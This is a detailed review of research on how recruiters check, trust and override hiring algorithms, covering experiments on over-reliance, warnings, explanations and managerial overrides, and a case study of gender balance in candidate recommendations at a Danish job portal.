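It is also unclear whether recruiters were reacting to the accuracy figures or to the wording of the instructions. The instructions said the 85% accurate tool had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the 75% accurate tool had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that the words mattered more than the percentages. If he is right, an employer could keep the more accurate tool and describe it less enthusiastically.

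### Why a better tool can lead to less checking

To illustrate the idea behind the experiment, suppose a recruiter can either accept a recommendation or check it against the résumé. On the same scale, the time and effort of checking count as 10 and the harm from an uncaught error counts as 100. Checking catches 80% of errors and never leads the recruiter to reject correct advice.

With a tool that is right 75% of the time, a check has a 20% chance of catching an error (25% × 80%). The check is therefore worth 20, which is more than it costs, so the recruiter checks every recommendation. Checking raises accuracy from 75% to 95%. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, a check has only an 8% chance of catching an error and is worth 8, which is less than it costs. The recruiter therefore stops checking, and accuracy stays at 90%.

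The recruiter stops checking the tool's recommendations once its accuracy passes 87.5%, the point where the benefit of a check equals the effort it takes. At that point, the pair's accuracy drops from about 97.5% to 87.5%, the accuracy of the tool alone.

The recruiter is being rational, not lazy, in checking only the 75% tool's recommendations. With that tool, each application costs 10 for checking and an average of 5 for the remaining errors, or 15 in total. With the 90% tool, the recruiter skips the checking and the errors cost an average of 10. The recruiter therefore has lower total costs with the more accurate tool, even though more decisions are wrong.

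The employer may see it differently, because a recruiter rarely bears the full cost of losing a good applicant. Suppose each error costs the employer 300, but the recruiter behaves as if it cost 100. The average cost per application is 25 with the 75% tool and 30 with the 90% tool, but the latter would fall to 16 if the recruiter also checked the 90% tool. The employer would do better to make checking easier or more rewarding than to buy a less accurate tool.

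The result assumes that the recruiter knows roughly how accurate the tool is but has no indication of which recommendations are doubtful. It also reverses under several conditions. A tool that is more than 95% accurate beats the checked 75% tool even if nobody checks it. If checking costs less than 8, the recruiter checks both tools, and accuracy is 98% with the better one and 95% with the other. The better tool also gives higher accuracy if the recruiter wrongly rejects more than one in 15 of the 75% tool's correct recommendations, because accuracy with the 75% tool then falls below 90%.

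Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment seem to have rejected far more than one in 15. With the 85% tool, they overrode roughly one correct recommendation in five. The experiment therefore supports the argument's claim about effort, since people took longer when they knew the tool was weaker, but not its assumption that extra effort mostly removes errors. *Putting a human in the loop* similarly reports that, outside hiring, letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations made them more willing to use it but made their decisions less accurate.

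In Dell'Acqua's own mathematical model, the recruiter decides case by case whether to check an applicant. The recruiter uses the software's signal to work out the probability that the applicant is good enough. If a correct decision is worth 1 and checking subtracts C, the recruiter checks only when that probability lies between C and 1 – C. With C = 0.1, for example, the recruiter checks an applicant with a 60% chance of being good enough but not one with a 95% chance. More precise software produces more probabilities near 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks fewer applicants.

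This model assumes that checking always reveals the right answer. Recruiters therefore make errors only when the tool is neither useless nor perfect, because they check everyone if it is useless and don't need to check anyone if it is perfect. Dell'Acqua also proves that algorithm aversion can never make decisions worse in the model, since a recruiter who underrates the tool checks more. The proof no longer holds if checking can introduce errors, as it seems to have done in his experiment.

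There is better evidence that the effort of checking matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI favourably.

### What recruiters say they trust

In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) compared how much recruiters said they trusted hiring software with what they did. The 694 participants came from a French online panel, and all helped screen applicants at work. Each read an advertisement for an HR manager and two résumés, one of which clearly fitted the job better.

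Participants saw either no recommendation or a recommendation for one of the two applicants. The recommendation came from either the head of a recruitment agency or "HR Predict", a fictional company's algorithm. It favoured the better applicant in some cases and the worse one in others. Participants then scored and ranked the applicants, and those who had received a recommendation rated how trustworthy it was.

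They trusted the human expert more, by 0.44 points on a nine-point scale. This was also true when the recommendation was wrong. Their choices showed the opposite pattern:

| Recommendation | Ranked the less suitable applicant first |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Wrong, from the human expert | 40.0% |
| Wrong, from the algorithm | 55.4% |

Without advice, about 64% of people chose the better applicant. Wrong advice from the algorithm reduced that share to about 45%, while wrong advice from the expert reduced it only to 60%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the algorithm was right, the share was roughly 70%, judging from the published totals. The algorithm's correct advice therefore had a much smaller effect than its wrong advice, even though more than a third of people chose wrongly without advice and could have benefited from it.

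These comparisons are between groups, so they don't show that the same people distrusted the algorithm and followed it. Among people who saw the wrong advice, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux found that those who trusted the recommendation more were somewhat more likely to choose the worse applicant, but the relationship was not statistically significant. People with more recruiting experience were also more likely to follow the wrong advice. This seems to conflict with Dell'Acqua's suggestion that experienced recruiters think more independently, though both analyses were exploratory.

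Trust ratings predict behaviour poorly partly because they don't measure reliance. A recruiter can sincerely value an expert's opinion above an algorithm's and still follow the algorithm when no expert is available. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux acknowledge that participants may also have assumed the software had detected something in the résumés that they had missed. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of people working with language models, cites research in which features of the task changed how much people relied on advice without changing the trust they reported. An employer would learn more from recording what recruiters do when a recommendation is wrong than from trust ratings.

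### Warnings and simpler displays

Kupfer and colleagues gave 93 people, nearly all of them students, a dashboard with ten applicants for each of two jobs, and asked them to choose the best five within ten minutes. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening individual applicants' pages.

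The researchers measured checking by time spent, clicks made and pages opened at each level of the dashboard. Checking was most clearly linked to better choices on the applicants' pages, where correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.49. Reading the transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot was less useful. Checking probably helped, because the errors were visible on the pages people opened, but more capable participants may also have both checked more and chosen better.

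In the first task, people who were warned that the system could make errors opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with eight in the group without the warning. In the second task, they spent more time on the chatbot transcripts. They did not choose significantly better applicants in either task, but they rated their own decisions more highly. A warning could therefore make recruiters more confident without making them more accurate.

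Reminding people that they were responsible for their choices and would have to explain them did not improve accuracy either. Replacing a single matching percentage with separate ratings for education, abilities and personality also did not improve it. Kupfer and colleagues still recommend warnings and less condensed displays to improve decisions, but their results don't support this. However, the task may have been too easy to show an improvement, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five.

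### Explanations

Another common proposal is for the software to explain its recommendations. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments that tested this with 1,403 students and HR employees. Each participant judged 16 résumés against a list of criteria, and half the applicants were suitable. Some participants received advice, which was right 75% of the time.

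In the experiment with HR employees, people without advice decided correctly 68% of the time. Those with advice were right 71% of the time when the advice was correct and 56% of the time when it was wrong. Overall, the advice gave them no advantage, although they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed it. Whether the advice supposedly came from a colleague or from AI made no significant difference.

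Three of the experiments, all with students, added explanations. Two used heatmaps, which shaded the words that most influenced the software's advice. The heatmaps did not help people recognise wrong advice, even with unlimited time. The last experiment used bars to show how fully the applicant met each criterion, with green for met and red for not met. The label "unsuitable" should have been an obvious mistake when an applicant had only green bars, but accuracy did not improve significantly.

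The bars did make people more confident. Participants who received wrong advice without the bars were less sure of their decisions than people with no advice at all, which might have prompted a second look. Adding the bars removed that doubt. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research suggesting that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile, which in the worked example means reducing the effort of a check or catching more errors. A heatmap shows which words the software used, but the recruiter still has to read the résumé to find out whether the software's conclusion is right.

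### Judging first, and planting errors

A recruiter could also record a decision before seeing the software's recommendation. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated criminal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged how likely three defendants were to be guilty. Half gave their judgement before seeing an AI assessment, and the others gave it afterwards. The AI was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third.

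For the third defendant, 66% of those who judged first gave the correct answer before they saw the AI's assessment. Only 37% of the other group did so after seeing it. This gap shows how much harm the wrong assessment did, but judging first also has to help after people have seen the advice. When those who had judged first saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answers, only 43% gave the correct one, so many had evidently abandoned a correct answer. Among those who had seen the assessment from the start, 34% were correct, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

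In a second experiment with 260 people, those who had not yet seen wrong advice again judged more accurately. Agudo and colleagues also cite a more encouraging experiment by other researchers on choosing healthier meals, in which people who answered before seeing the AI's advice accepted less of its wrong advice, though they still accepted some. *Is That Clear?* notes that methods that make people deliberate can reduce over-reliance, but users tend to rate them lower.

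Recruiters who must judge each candidate before seeing the algorithm's recommendation have to read every résumé before the software can save them any time. An employer could instead ask them to do this for a random sample of résumés. Even if that didn't improve decisions, it would record what recruiters thought before they saw the recommendation, which ordinary hiring records don't include.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest adding errors to the system and pointing them out when recruiters miss them. They did not test this, but they cite experiments on industrial process control in which people who had experienced a system's failures during training relied on it less afterwards.

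The worked example shows why adding deliberate errors might succeed. With a 90% accurate tool, a check is worth 8 to the recruiter, less than its cost of 10. If the employer replaces one recommendation in 20 with a deliberate error, the share of wrong recommendations rises to 14.5% and a check becomes worth 11.6. The recruiter starts checking again and catches most of the genuine errors too. This works only if the recruiter loses as much by missing a planted error as by missing a real one. The employer also has to correct every planted error before it affects an applicant, and recruiters who learn about the practice may start rejecting good advice.

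Trials with language models have not yet shown which of these remedies would work in recruitment. *Is That Clear?*, a study outside hiring, gave people three answers from a language model, two of which broke one of the user's requirements. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, still calls for randomised comparisons of people working alone, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction linked to evidence from the application. It recommends measuring how long people take, how often they correct the system, and how serious the remaining errors are.

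## Managers who overrode a hiring test

Unlike Dell'Acqua, employers can't check their decisions against known correct answers, and they usually have records only of the people they hired. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li used such records from 15 companies to study whether managers who overrode a hiring test got better workers. The people those managers hired tended to leave sooner.

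### The test and its introduction

The companies hired for low-skilled service work similar to data entry, call-centre work or marking standardised tests. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, cognitive ability and likely behaviour in various work situations. The vendor's algorithm gave each applicant a colour rating based on how earlier workers' answers related to their later records, especially how long they stayed in the job. About 48% of applicants were rated green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red.

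The study refers to the people who used these colours as managers, though the vendor calls them recruiters and they generally did not supervise the people they hired. They could also use résumés and interviews. Their employers encouraged them to consider the test but let them hire whomever they preferred.

The companies introduced the test at some locations earlier than at others, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare changes at locations that had just started testing with changes over the same months at locations that had not. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. Among workers who had already left, those hired before testing had stayed 252 days on average and those hired afterwards only 116, mainly because the first group had started earlier and had more time for long stays. After adjusting for this and for local conditions, the researchers estimate that testing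 lengthened stays by about 26%. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the companies chose when and where to start testing, but it suggests that the colours contained useful information.

### Counting overrides

Hoffman and colleagues count an override, which they call an exception, whenever a manager hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or hires a red applicant while a yellow or green one goes unhired. They divide the total by the largest number of overrides the manager could have made with the same applicants and number of hires.

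Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of three greens, which counts as three overrides. The manager would have made the most overrides possible by hiring both reds and one yellow. Each red would then be ahead of five greens and two yellows, and the yellow ahead of five greens, for a total of 19. The manager's override rate is therefore 3/19, or about 16%. The average across the study's applicant pools was 22%.

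After testing began, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people. Managers whose override rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 5% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. This result is barely statistically significant. The median worker in the study stayed 99 days, so 5% is about five days. The difference is about 15% between managers near the top and bottom of the range of override rates.

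Locations where managers overrode the test more often also gained less from it. The test increased how long hires stayed in the job by about 26% at locations with an average override rate, but by only about 10% at locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

### What a manager might know

These results don't directly show that any particular override was a mistake. A manager may have chosen a yellow applicant who interviewed very well over a green one who was rude to the receptionist. Hoffman and colleagues therefore consider what the overall pattern would be if managers overrode the test only for good reasons.

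In their model, a manager tries to maximise (1 – k)a + kb, where a is the applicant's value to the company and b is anything else that sways the manager, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression from an interview. For a manager who cares only about the company's interests and judges without bias, k is 0. Such a manager overrides the test only when private information justifies it, so more overrides should mean better hires. As k rises, the manager also overrides for bad reasons and the hires get worse. Hires stayed for less time under managers with high override rates, which suggests that bias or error accounts for some of the overrides.

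Even so, banning overrides might not help. Suppose one manager makes ten overrides that each improve the choice, and another makes the same ten plus ten more that do as much harm as the first ten do good. The second manager gets worse results than the first, but a ban would make the first manager's hires worse without improving the second's.

### The applicants who were not hired

Judging an override requires knowing how long the rejected green applicant would have stayed. Comparing the yellow hire with green hires in general doesn't show this, because the manager may have had a good reason to reject that particular applicant.

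Hoffman and colleagues make a more direct comparison using applicants whom a manager passed over one month but who started work in a later one. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them from the same pool, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence against hiring reds is stronger. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired first, and passed-over yellows roughly 12% longer. An employer could use these results to justify questioning every red hire, but they are a weak basis for stopping managers from choosing a yellow applicant over a green one.

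Even this comparison leaves out applicants who were never hired. The passed-over applicants who were eventually hired may have been the best of those rejected. If so, the rest might have left sooner, and more of the overrides might have been sound.

The researchers also couldn't see job offers. If a green applicant turned down the job and the manager then hired a yellow one, the records show an override that the manager didn't choose. The main result held when the researchers kept only applicant pools with at least as many greens as hires, where managers were less likely to run out of willing green applicants. Some false overrides probably remain, but they would explain the result only if certain managers consistently got more refusals than colleagues at the same location.

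### Whether a long stay means a good hire

How long workers stay matters in these jobs because companies pay for weeks of training and one worker in six leaves within a month. But a manager might reasonably prefer someone who works quickly for three months to someone who works slowly for five.

Hoffman and colleagues compared workers' output per hour, which six of the companies recorded for some of their workers. Managers who overrode the test more often did not hire faster workers. The estimate was slightly negative, and the data rule out all but a very small benefit. It is therefore unlikely that managers were deliberately choosing faster workers over ones who would stay longer.

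In the same records, however, green workers were no more productive per hour than yellow or red ones, and the test had no clear effect on output when companies introduced it. The test seems to have identified people who would stay. The study did not measure other qualities a manager might value, such as honesty or patience with customers.

### A coin flip among applicants the algorithm approved

Bo Cowgill, an economist at Columbia University, avoided some of these problems by randomising who got an interview. His *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020) describes an experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on four years of past applications to predict from a résumé who would receive a job offer. The algorithm then scored about 40,000 new applicants and approved roughly 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least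 10%.

Half of these 800 applicants, chosen at random, were guaranteed an interview. Experienced recruiters screened the other half as usual, without knowing what the algorithm had recommended. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment.

About 80% of the approved applicants in the first group were interviewed, and the rest withdrew. In the second group, recruiters chose to interview about 50%. The extra 30% in the first group were therefore applicants the algorithm approved but a recruiter would have rejected, most often for lacking qualifications. Cowgill estimates that 37% of these candidates passed and received an offer.

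Cowgill reports that candidates whom the algorithm chose but recruiters would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews than candidates both had chosen, and that they wrote more code once hired. He leaves several comparison figures blank in the draft and doesn't specify whether the 14% is relative or in percentage points, so the pass rate for candidates both had chosen could be about 32% or 23%. But the 37% pass rate for those only the algorithm chose shows that recruiters were turning away many people whom the company's interviewers would have wanted to hire.

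Cowgill reports that the algorithm increased the hiring of non-traditional candidates, such as women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people with no referral or previous work experience, and that these candidates accounted for the gains in productivity. The draft's section on differences between groups contains only a heading, so it is hard to judge how large or certain these effects were.

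Cowgill also measured how much recruiters relied on the algorithm. After the coin flip had guaranteed someone an interview, recruiters learned that the algorithm had recommended the interview and said whether they agreed. They agreed in 85% of cases, compared with 60% when recruiters didn't know its recommendation. Most of this deference was probably sensible, given how well the extra candidates did. But the recruiters had no information about the algorithm's accuracy, so they might have deferred just as readily to a worse one.

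### How an algorithm can copy or correct past bias

The algorithm was trained on recruiters' past decisions, yet it helped people whom recruiters tended to reject. Cowgill argues that this happened because the recruiters were inconsistent. They sometimes interviewed unusual candidates, and the algorithm could learn from how those interviews went.

Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses whether to interview an applicant from a famous university, who would pass 30% of the time, or one from a little-known college, who would pass 60% of the time. If the recruiter picks the second applicant in 40% of cases, 24% of applicants from the little-known college receive offers (40% × 60%), compared with 18% of those from the famous university (60% × 30%). An algorithm that predicts offers from these records will then rank applicants from the little-known college higher, despite the recruiter's bias.

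If the recruiter picks the little-known college only 20% of the time, the figures become 12% and 24%. The algorithm will now choose the famous university every time, which is worse than the recruiter, who occasionally chose the stronger applicant. It will also seem more accurate when the company tests it on past decisions, because consistent decisions are easier to predict. An algorithm can fit the records well and still be wrong about a whole group.

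### Should employers limit discretion?

In a 2015 abstract quoted in Club Troppo's *Another one for the robots* (2015), Hoffman and colleagues argued that companies "can improve worker quality by limiting managerial discretion". In the abstract of the published version, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) more cautiously report that managers who appear to hire against the test end up with worse hires on average. Cowgill goes further and reports finding no group of candidates for whom human judgement did better. But that comparison used only applicants the algorithm had approved, so it can't show whether recruiters would have spotted good people among those it rejected.

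*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) sets out the case for keeping some discretion. Its example is a hypothetical employer that automatically rejects applicants who are predicted to leave within a year. A model that predicts well for people the company has hired may not predict well for everyone who applies. An applicant may also be able to explain a career break or demonstrate the required skill, but nobody can take this into account under a rule without exceptions.

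A hiring model that predicts well at one company may not do so at another. Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026), in *Learning about Markets from Models*, studied three large employers in Mexico that gave applicants the same 42-question personality test. Each employer had its own model for predicting who would stay more than 90 days. When comparing a worker who stayed with one who left, each model ranked the one who stayed higher at least 85% of the time at its own company, but did no better than chance at the others. For applicants with middling scores, greater emotional control predicted longer stays at two companies and shorter stays at the third. A manager would therefore be right to ignore a recommendation based on another company's model, even if the model predicts well at that company.

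The two positions are compatible. Suppose managers and a test disagree about 1,000 applicants, exactly one of them is right each time, and managers are right in 400 cases. Always following the test gives 600 correct decisions. But suppose 100 of the applicants have had career breaks, and managers are right about 70 of those. If the employer allows overrides only for these applicants, it gets 640 correct decisions. It is difficult to identify the groups for which overrides should be allowed, because a manager can always claim that a favourite applicant is a special case.

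In *The Hiring Revolution*, an interview with the economic consultancy Analysis Group, Hoffman now says that the link between overrides and shorter stays varied across managers, and that companies should guide human judgement rather than replace it. The original study suggests giving managers more feedback on how their hires turn out or tying their pay more closely to it, but notes that its results may not apply to skilled work or teams, where a manager's own impressions may be more useful.

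### Overrides of a language model's ratings

There is still little evidence on how often recruiters override language models, or with what result. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (Chekin, Malyugin and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from a commercial service in which a small model, trained to imitate a language model, rates candidates on points such as job title, skills and seniority. Recruiters can confirm or correct each rating. Of 927 recorded recruiter ratings, 888 (95.8%) matched the system's, and 34 of the 39 disagreements concerned seniority.

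The true rate of agreement could be quite different. Recruiters saw the system's rating before giving their own, and they opened the correction form for only 144 of the 873 candidates they reviewed. The 927 ratings are also exactly as many as 120 fully completed forms would contain, so saving a form may have recorded every rating on it, including ones the recruiter had not considered.

The corrections look fairly sound. The original language model matched the recruiters' recorded ratings in all but three cases, so at least 36 of the 39 corrections changed the rating to match the model's. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because the developers had used recruiters' feedback to refine the model's instructions. Chekin and colleagues also don't report hiring outcomes, so we don't know whether the corrections led to better hires.

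High agreement between hiring managers and an algorithm isn't necessarily a good sign. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that, of two equally accurate algorithms, an employer should choose the one that agrees less with its managers, because an algorithm whose assessments closely match theirs gives them little new information.

### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

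To find out whether managers have useful private information, an employer could ask them to record a choice before they see the test's recommendation, then follow the recommendation in a random sample of the cases where the two disagree. The sample would need to include people whom managers chose and the test rejected. Cowgill's experiment covered only the opposite kind of disagreement, because it gave interviews to people the algorithm approved and recruiters rejected but never turned away anyone a recruiter wanted to interview. Hoffman and colleagues studied managers who favoured low scorers, but nobody had randomised those decisions.

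Employers could also hire a small random sample of low-scoring applicants who meet the basic requirements, which would show how many good workers the test misses. A cheaper option is to collect scores before anyone uses them. Alidaee and colleagues had such data because the Mexican employers kept hiring in their usual way while new workers took the test. They could therefore check how long low scorers stayed, but only for those who had been hired under the old process.

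In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) followed applicants whether or not a particular company hired them. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately scored 1,019 interviews for technology jobs, and the researchers looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn a year later. The AI scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found work and how senior it was. They also favoured women and underrepresented racial minorities more than the recruiters' scores did. But these outcomes reflect employers' hiring decisions and don't measure how well applicants did their jobs. Most Fortune 100 companies use the same tool, so some of its apparent accuracy could come from other employers acting on similar scores.

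With any of these methods, researchers would need to report results for separate groups, including people with unusual careers, as well as averages. They would also need samples large enough to tell a real difference from chance, and measures of performance as well as length of stay. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* proposes testing a system that asks for more information or leaves the decision to a person when it is unsure. Researchers can randomise what recruiters in a working business see, as Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) did with reports from AI interviews in *Better Together*. The main obstacle is therefore persuading employers to act against a manager's or a test's advice often enough to learn which was right.

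## Recruiters and a candidate recommender at a Danish job portal

An employer's ordinary records can show whether recruiters pass on a skew in their recommendations, even without a randomised experiment. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined 27 months of such records from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Participants in the University of Washington experiment mostly copied the skew in their recommendations. Jobindex's recruiters received a list that under-represented women, but contacted a more gender-balanced group of people. It is less clear how much the list contributed to this balance.

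### Optional recommendations and a separate search

Companies pay Jobindex to find people who might suit a vacancy. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs, contact likely candidates and encourage them to apply. This work, called sourcing, comes early in the hiring process, and the recruiters rarely learn who got the job.

Since 2023, recruiters have been shown a list of 100 candidates when they start on a job. A model compares the text of the job advertisement with each CV and predicts how well they match. Recruiters can contact people from the list or skip it. Either way, they can search the database themselves with keywords and filters such as location and education. This search engine has no AI ranking. Jobindex tells recruiters to contact 15 to 25 people per job, and on average they contact 23.

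Search results hide each person's name, photo, date of birth and gender. Jobindex removed names and photos in 2021 so that recruiters would not take age or gender into account. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the model learned its skew from decisions made when recruiters could still see these details.

The data cover 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025, each handled by a single recruiter. Recruiters consulted the list for 37,070 of them and skipped it for 21,695.

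### The conditional demographic parity ratio

Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance with the conditional demographic parity ratio, which here is women's selection rate divided by men's within a defined pool of people. A ratio of 1 means recruiters select women and men at equal rates. Unlike the impact ratio, it exceeds 1 when recruiters select women at the higher rate.

"Conditional" means that the comparison holds relevant factors fixed, such as being qualified for the job. A proof in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) shows that conditional parity amounts to selecting the same proportion of each group once those factors are fixed. The choice of measure came from interviews with 40 recruiters, other Jobindex employees, job seekers and companies, described in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025).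 Many interviewees wanted to compare a shortlist with the qualified people available.

The main results use every CV online at the time as the pool, whether or not the person could do the job. If many of Jobindex's clients want electricians, and most electricians are men, the ratio will fall below 1 even if recruiters treat male and female electricians alike.

An analysis by occupation partly addresses this objection. Kaya and Bogers compared the people contacted in each of 87 job categories with the CVs in that category, and found that recruiters favoured men in about 85% of them. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.87 for nurses and midwives, although women had posted 70.5% of the CVs in the latter category. Recruiters favoured women for medical secretary jobs, where the ratio was 2.43. The mix of jobs therefore doesn't explain all of the skew. But the categories are broad, and the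 figures don't separate jobs where recruiters consulted the list from those where they skipped it.

### More balanced than the recommendations

The main results are averages of monthly ratios:

| Group of candidates | Women's selection rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Top recommendations alone | 0.70 |
| Contacted after manual search only | 0.81 |
| Contacted from the recommended list | 0.79 |
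| Found by manual search after viewing the list | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted when the recruiter consulted the list | 0.85 |

The first row is hypothetical and assumes that Jobindex had automatically contacted the highest-ranked candidates for each job, in the same number as the recruiter actually contacted. The full list of 100 was more skewed, at 0.64.

These ratios correspond to small differences in the number of women contacted. If women and men each had half the CVs online, 23 contacts would include 11.5 women at parity. They would include about 9.5 with the top recommendations alone, 10.3 with manual search only and 10.6 when the recruiter consulted the list. Consulting the list rather than only searching manually is therefore associated with contacting roughly one more woman for every four jobs.

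The paper's text overstates this last difference. It gives the gap between the combined process and manual search as 0.063, but the values in the paper's table, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by 0.041. Kaya and Bogers probably copied the wrong number, since 0.063 is the gap between 0.876 (manual search after the list) and 0.813. They report different p-values for the two comparisons, so the test behind the smaller gap may still be sound.

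Manual search was also skewed. When recruiters skipped the recommended list, the candidates who appeared in their own searches had a women-to-men ratio of 0.69, about the same as the top recommendations. Most of the skew therefore arose before recruiters judged anyone, and their choices then reduced it. Among candidates they saw in their own searches, they contacted women at a rate about 18% higher than men (0.813 divided by 0.687). Among those they saw on the recommended list, the figure was about 22%.

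Kaya and Bogers think closer scrutiny explains the improvement, because the ratio rises from the people recruiters saw, to those whose CVs they opened, to those they contacted. However, recruiters opened a median of 16 CVs per job and contacted a median of 21 people. They must have contacted some people after reading only the short entry in the results, so being contacted isn't a reliable sign of closer reading.

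### What may have let recruiters correct the skew

Recruiters could ignore the list, but evidence from other settings suggests that this option alone does little to make people less dependent on advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people hard questions about films and offered AI advice that was usually wrong. With no advice and no money at stake, participants declined to answer about a third of the time. The rate fell to 2% in an experiment where they could ask for advice and 1% in one where it appeared automatically.

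The experiment on healthier meals mentioned earlier, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), gives slightly more support to optional advice. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked for it, while others had to wait for it or answer first. When the AI misidentified the main source of carbohydrate, people using these three designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% when the suggestion appeared at once. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the benefit may not have come from making the advice optional.

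Having their own search tool probably mattered more. It let recruiters find people the list had left out, such as a woman the model ranked 101st. The published ratios suggest that they used it heavily. The overall ratio of 0.85 is about a quarter of the way from the ratio for their own searches (0.88) to the ratio for the list (0.79), so only about a quarter of the people they contacted in these jobs seem to have come from the list.

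Recruiters also had 15 to 25 people to contact rather than one person to hire. *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants imagined hiring for a technology company and chose among three candidates for each role. They chose women 18.0% of the time when they filled five roles together, but 7.4% of the time when they filled only one. Chang and colleagues attribute this difference to people paying more attention to diversity when they choose a group.

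This explanation fits Jobindex poorly because Chang and colleagues showed participants photographs, while Jobindex's search results hid gender. The effect also does not extend reliably to other groups. *Too Old to Be a Diversity Hire* (Jolles, Juanchich and Piccoli, 2023) tested it with older candidates in five experiments and found it in only two, with no effect overall.

A simpler possibility is that recruiters with 23 places don't have to choose between a recommended man and a woman they found themselves, because they can contact both. Participants in the University of Washington experiment had to leave out at least one qualified candidate, and a hiring manager with one job to fill can choose only one person.

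### Correcting a skew without seeing it

Kaya and Bogers consider the arrangement consistent with the conditions for effective human oversight in Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. These conditions are that the person overseeing a system has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, controls their own actions, and intends to reduce the risk. Jobindex's recruiters clearly had the power, since they could ignore the list entirely.

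It is doubtful that they had the knowledge. A recruiter who can't see gender in the results can't easily tell that a list contains too few women. In the earlier interviews, Kaya and Bogers described a list with only men near the top, and none of the ten recruiters considered whether they could detect such a skew. Two assumed that the ranking reflected only their search criteria. Another admitted to getting distracted at around the 20th CV, so recruiters may not read a list of 100 closely.

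It therefore seems unlikely that recruiters were deliberately correcting a gender bias, though some may have guessed gender from details in a CV. Recruiters may instead have judged work histories differently from the model, in ways that happened to favour women.

### Did consulting the list help?

Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of recruiter and algorithm is "more than the sum of its parts", and that seeing the recommendations benefits recruiters' later searches. But recruiters decided for each job whether to consult the list, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed, so use of the list was not randomized.

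The jobs where recruiters consulted the list of recommendations seem to have differed from those where they skipped it. The model produced a list for every job, whether or not the recruiter consulted it. The full list had a ratio of 0.659 in the jobs where recruiters consulted it and 0.642 across all jobs, which implies about 0.61 where they skipped it. Because the same model produced all the lists, this gap of nearly 0.05 must come from the jobs or the CVs available for them. It is as large as the 0.041 gap between the people recruiters contacted with and without the list. For the top recommendations alone, the implied gap is about 0.03. Recruiters' choice of which jobs to use the list for could therefore account for most, and perhaps all, of the apparent benefit.

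The ratio of 0.88 for searches after viewing the list is even harder to interpret, because it leaves out everyone the recruiter had already contacted from the list. Suppose women and men have equal numbers of CVs online, and a recruiter would contact the same 12 men and 10 women with or without recommendations. Without the list, the recruiter finds them all by searching, and the ratio is 10/12, or 0.83. If six of the men and four of the women are on the list and the recruiter contacts them from there, the later search adds six men and six women, a ratio of 1. The search looks more balanced, even though the recruiter has contacted the same people.

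The evidence that recruiters learned to use the list better is also weak. In the jobs where they consulted it, the people they contacted became a more balanced group over the 27 months, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters were learning its strengths and weaknesses. But the recommendations for those jobs also became more balanced, although Jobindex never retrained the model. Kaya and Bogers think a change in the CV database may explain the improvement in the top recommendations, and it could also explain the recruiters' improvement.

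Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance, so it seems unlikely that the gap arose because a few unusually even-handed recruiters consulted the list more often.

### Inferred gender and unobserved hires

Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in 2021. About 41% of the CVs included a self-reported gender, and Kaya and Bogers inferred it from first names for another 36%. When they tested the method on people whose gender they knew, it classified 94.5% of them, and about 99% of those classifications were correct. But it left about 38% of the CVs without a self-reported gender unclassified, because the person had left the name blank or had a name the method didn't recognise.

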